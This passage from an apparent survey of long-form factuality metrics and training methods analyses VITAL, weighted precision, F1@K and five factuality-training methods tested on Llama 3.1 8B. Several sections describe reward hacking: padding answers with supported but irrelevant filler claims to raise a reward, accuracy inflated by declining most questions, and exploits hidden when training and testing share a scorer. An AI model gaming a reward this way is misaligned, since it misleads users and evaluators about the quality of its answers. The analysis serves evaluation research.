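The last row of the table separates original answers from false ones best, but it also flags 45% of the originals. In a batch with equal numbers of each, a third of the flagged answers would be originals. Some of these flagged originals may contain real mistakes by GPT-4o.

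VITAL works less well for open-ended requests, such as biographies. When GPT-4o falsified a key fact in these answers, precision on vital claims fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims per answer as vital, so one error had little effect on the score.

Two features of the test may also make VITAL look better than it is. The versions with a missing fact had lost more than one claim, since the average number of claims for single-answer questions fell from 22.4 to 16.9. GPT-4o also chose both which fact to alter and which claims were vital, so the results don't show that people would make the same choices.

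Instead of ignoring the less important claims, a scorer can give them less weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) defines

weighted precision = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

If an answer has 20 claims and only the key one is false, its ordinary precision is 0.95. Giving the key claim a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1 lowers precision to 19/29, or about 0.66. With a weight of 3 for the key claim, it is 19/22, or about 0.86. The score depends heavily on the weights, and Wanner and colleagues admit that it isn't clear where the weights should come from.

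### Trivial and repeated claims

Trivial or repeated claims can also raise a text's precision. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because K such claims would also get full recall. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

Amatya and colleagues found milder cases in real output. VeriScore extracted the titles of Mindy Smith's songs as separate claims and marked them as supported, although a title alone is not a claim. In another biography, it counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader twice, because it had extracted the claim once with "a community leader" and once with "an community leader".

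### What an answer leaves out

Precision doesn't measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate but incomplete biography of Mary I of England, which says that she was queen and that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it.

Neither can F1@K, which counts only supported claims. Amatya and colleagues tested how much it depends on K by recalculating it for the same biographies with values of K taken from different groups of models. K was 5 for a group that included several models trained to give very short answers, and 29 when the group was a single model. The untrained model's F1@K was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29.

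Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to a fixed K because the number of facts an answer needs depends on the question, not on how much other models write. They retrieve documents about the question and extract a list of reference facts. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). A fact's importance is

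importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

Suppose α = β = 1 and a question has three reference facts, with importance 2, 1 and 0.5. An answer that covers only the last two has an ordinary recall of 2/3 ≈ 0.67 but a weighted recall of 1.5/3.5 ≈ 0.43.

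Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts and found that models cover a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list. They also conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision.

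No model's precision on biographies exceeded 14.1%, but thin evidence probably explains much of this. The retrieved documents yielded only about 11 reference facts per biography, and most of the failed claims were unsupported, not contradicted. Jafari and colleagues also didn't compare the importance ratings with human ones.

### A reward that grows with filler

These weaknesses become more serious when someone uses the score to train a model, because training favours whatever raises the score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training for precision tends to make answers shorter and less detailed. It proposes a reward with three terms:

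reward = S/(1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂ × judge

S and T are VeriScore's counts of supported and extracted claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third uses a language model to judge whether the answer is relevant. The released settings set λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 0.1, so the first term dominates.

The extra 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also makes the first term rise with T when precision stays the same. Since S = PT, that term equals P × T/(1 + T). At a precision of 0.8, it is 0.67 for 5 claims, 0.73 for 10 and 0.78 for 40.

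Adding one more claim raises the expected value of this term whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S/(1 + T), the term's current value. For a model that knows little about its subject, that is a low bar. Suppose that it writes 20 claims about an obscure person and 7 are supported. The first term is 7/21 = 0.33. If it adds ten true but general statements about the person's profession, the term rises to 17/31 = 0.55. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so it can't make up the difference. (Plain precision would also rise, from 0.35 to 0.57.)

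Amatya and colleagues call such supported but irrelevant statements filler claims. For example, when they asked one of their trained models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, its answer would probably have contained no claims, and the term would have been zero.

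### Five training methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual:

- *FLAME* ranks a model's answers to factual prompts by precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.
- *FactAlign* labels an answer as good if its F1@100 from SAFE is above the model's average. It also labels individual sentences.
- *KnowRL* uses short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, declining to answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1, with further points for format and for supported facts in the model's reasoning.
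- *FactGRPO* is their name for the method with the S/(1 + T) reward.
- *FAITH* estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, puts the estimate in the prompt, and rewards correct answers and appropriate refusals.

They first tried to repeat each method's published results in its original setup, and none came out in full. FLAME improved factuality, as published, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons for helpfulness against a standard training method, down from the published 51.2%. (The researchers had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired judge, which may explain part of the gap.)

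An accuracy measure that leaves out declined questions can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. KnowRL's released model declined 93% of 500 short questions. Its accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published gain, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

For a fair comparison, the researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and scored the long answers with VeriScore. The table gives their results for biographies. The last two columns exclude claims that a language model judged irrelevant.

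| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

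FAITH has the highest precision because it writes very little. Its biographies are one sentence long and average three words, compared with 274 words for the untrained model. They became short because FAITH's first training stage has the model imitate short answers to quiz-style questions. On 248 general prompts, most of FAITH's answers contained no claims, and Amatya and colleagues scored these as zero. Its precision on those prompts was 0.101, but would have been 0.781 without the empty answers.

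The only statistically significant gains on biographies were in FAITH's precision after filtering and in FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which rose by 0.017. Adding FactGRPO to the group of models raised the median number of claims to 23, and with K at 23 its F1 gain was no longer significant. No method made a significant gain on the general prompts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, FAITH's accuracy was about 25 points below the untrained model's, and FactGRPO's about 18 points below.

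The rewards had little effect. Every method except FactAlign, which starts from an already trained model, first trains the model to imitate example answers. Training on the reward afterwards changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points, and none of these changes was significant. FactGRPO's drop on TruthfulQA also appeared before the reward training.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's very short answers. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check.

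These results come from one small model. The researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, used smaller training budgets than the original papers, and ran each method once. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that its training raised biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%, and a run this short can't rule out a gain of that size. The lack of substantial improvement is much better evidence about these runs than about the methods.

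### Did training cause the filler?

Of FactGRPO's biographies, 36% contained filler claims, and those with more filler tended to earn a higher reward. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning a model learns to raise its reward without doing the task better. Their data show that the reward favors filler, but not that FactGRPO learned to write it.

Filler was at least as common with the other methods that gave long answers, appearing in up to 46% of their biographies. The relevance filter removed about 1.1 supported claims from each of FactGRPO's biographies and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. FactGRPO's average reward also hardly changed during training, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. (The Diego Suarez example came from a first run that had left out the relevance term by mistake, though a second run with the term gave similar scores.)

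The results on the general prompts fit the researchers' explanation a little better. The filter removed 4.4 supported claims per answer from FactGRPO and 4.0 from the untrained model. It also lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points, the largest drop of any method. With only one run per method, the difference of 0.4 filler claims per answer could be due to chance.

The filter reduced precision for every model that gave long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general prompts. These drops are upper limits because the filter removed too many claims. A human check found it correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

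### When the reward and the test share a scorer

Three of the five original papers used the same kind of scorer for training and testing. FLAME used FActScore for both, FactAlign used SAFE, and FactGRPO used VeriScore. If training exploits a weakness in the scorer, the test has the same weakness, so the result looks like progress.

Suppose a model's answer has 14 true claims and 6 false ones, and training teaches the model to add 10 true but irrelevant claims. Precision rises from 14/20 = 0.70 to 24/30 = 0.80, although the reader still gets the same 6 false claims. Switching from VeriScore to SAFE might not reveal the problem, since SAFE's relevance check could miss some of the irrelevant claims, and FActScore has no such check.

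Training could also make the two kinds of error in the opening example unequal. A model gets a higher reward if it writes more false claims of the kind the verifier tends to accept and fewer true claims of the kind it tends to reject. If wrongly accepted claims rose from 12 to 20 and wrongly rejected ones fell from 12 to 4, the score would rise from 0.60 to 0.76 with no change in accuracy. Amatya and colleagues didn't test for this risk.

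A measure left out of the reward can expose such problems. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with several rewards. They measured its FActScore, its recall on the LongWiki test, and how often a judge preferred its LongFact answers to those the model gave before training.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | Answers preferred |
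|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 0.503 | – |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 0.472 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.616 | 70.3% |
| The researchers' own reward | 55.7% | 0.663 | 79.3% |

Training on FActScore produced the highest FActScore, but the resulting answers lost about 70% of the comparisons. The researchers' own reward combines a checklist of verified facts that the original model can already state with a small model that estimates whether each claim is true. When the researchers trained a different starting model using only the truth estimates, its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but its LongWiki recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369.

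Judges often favour longer answers, and rewarding the number of claims encourages length, which weakens the preference results. The damage from training on FActScore also varied. When Li and colleagues trained the different starting model with that reward, its answers won 54.7% of the comparisons on LongFact but only 35.9% on Factory, a harder set of prompts.

Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both relevant and supported, but they haven't tested this. Using their own relevance filter for this reward would be risky, because nearly half of the claims it removed in the human check were relevant. A model trained with it could learn to leave out useful facts.
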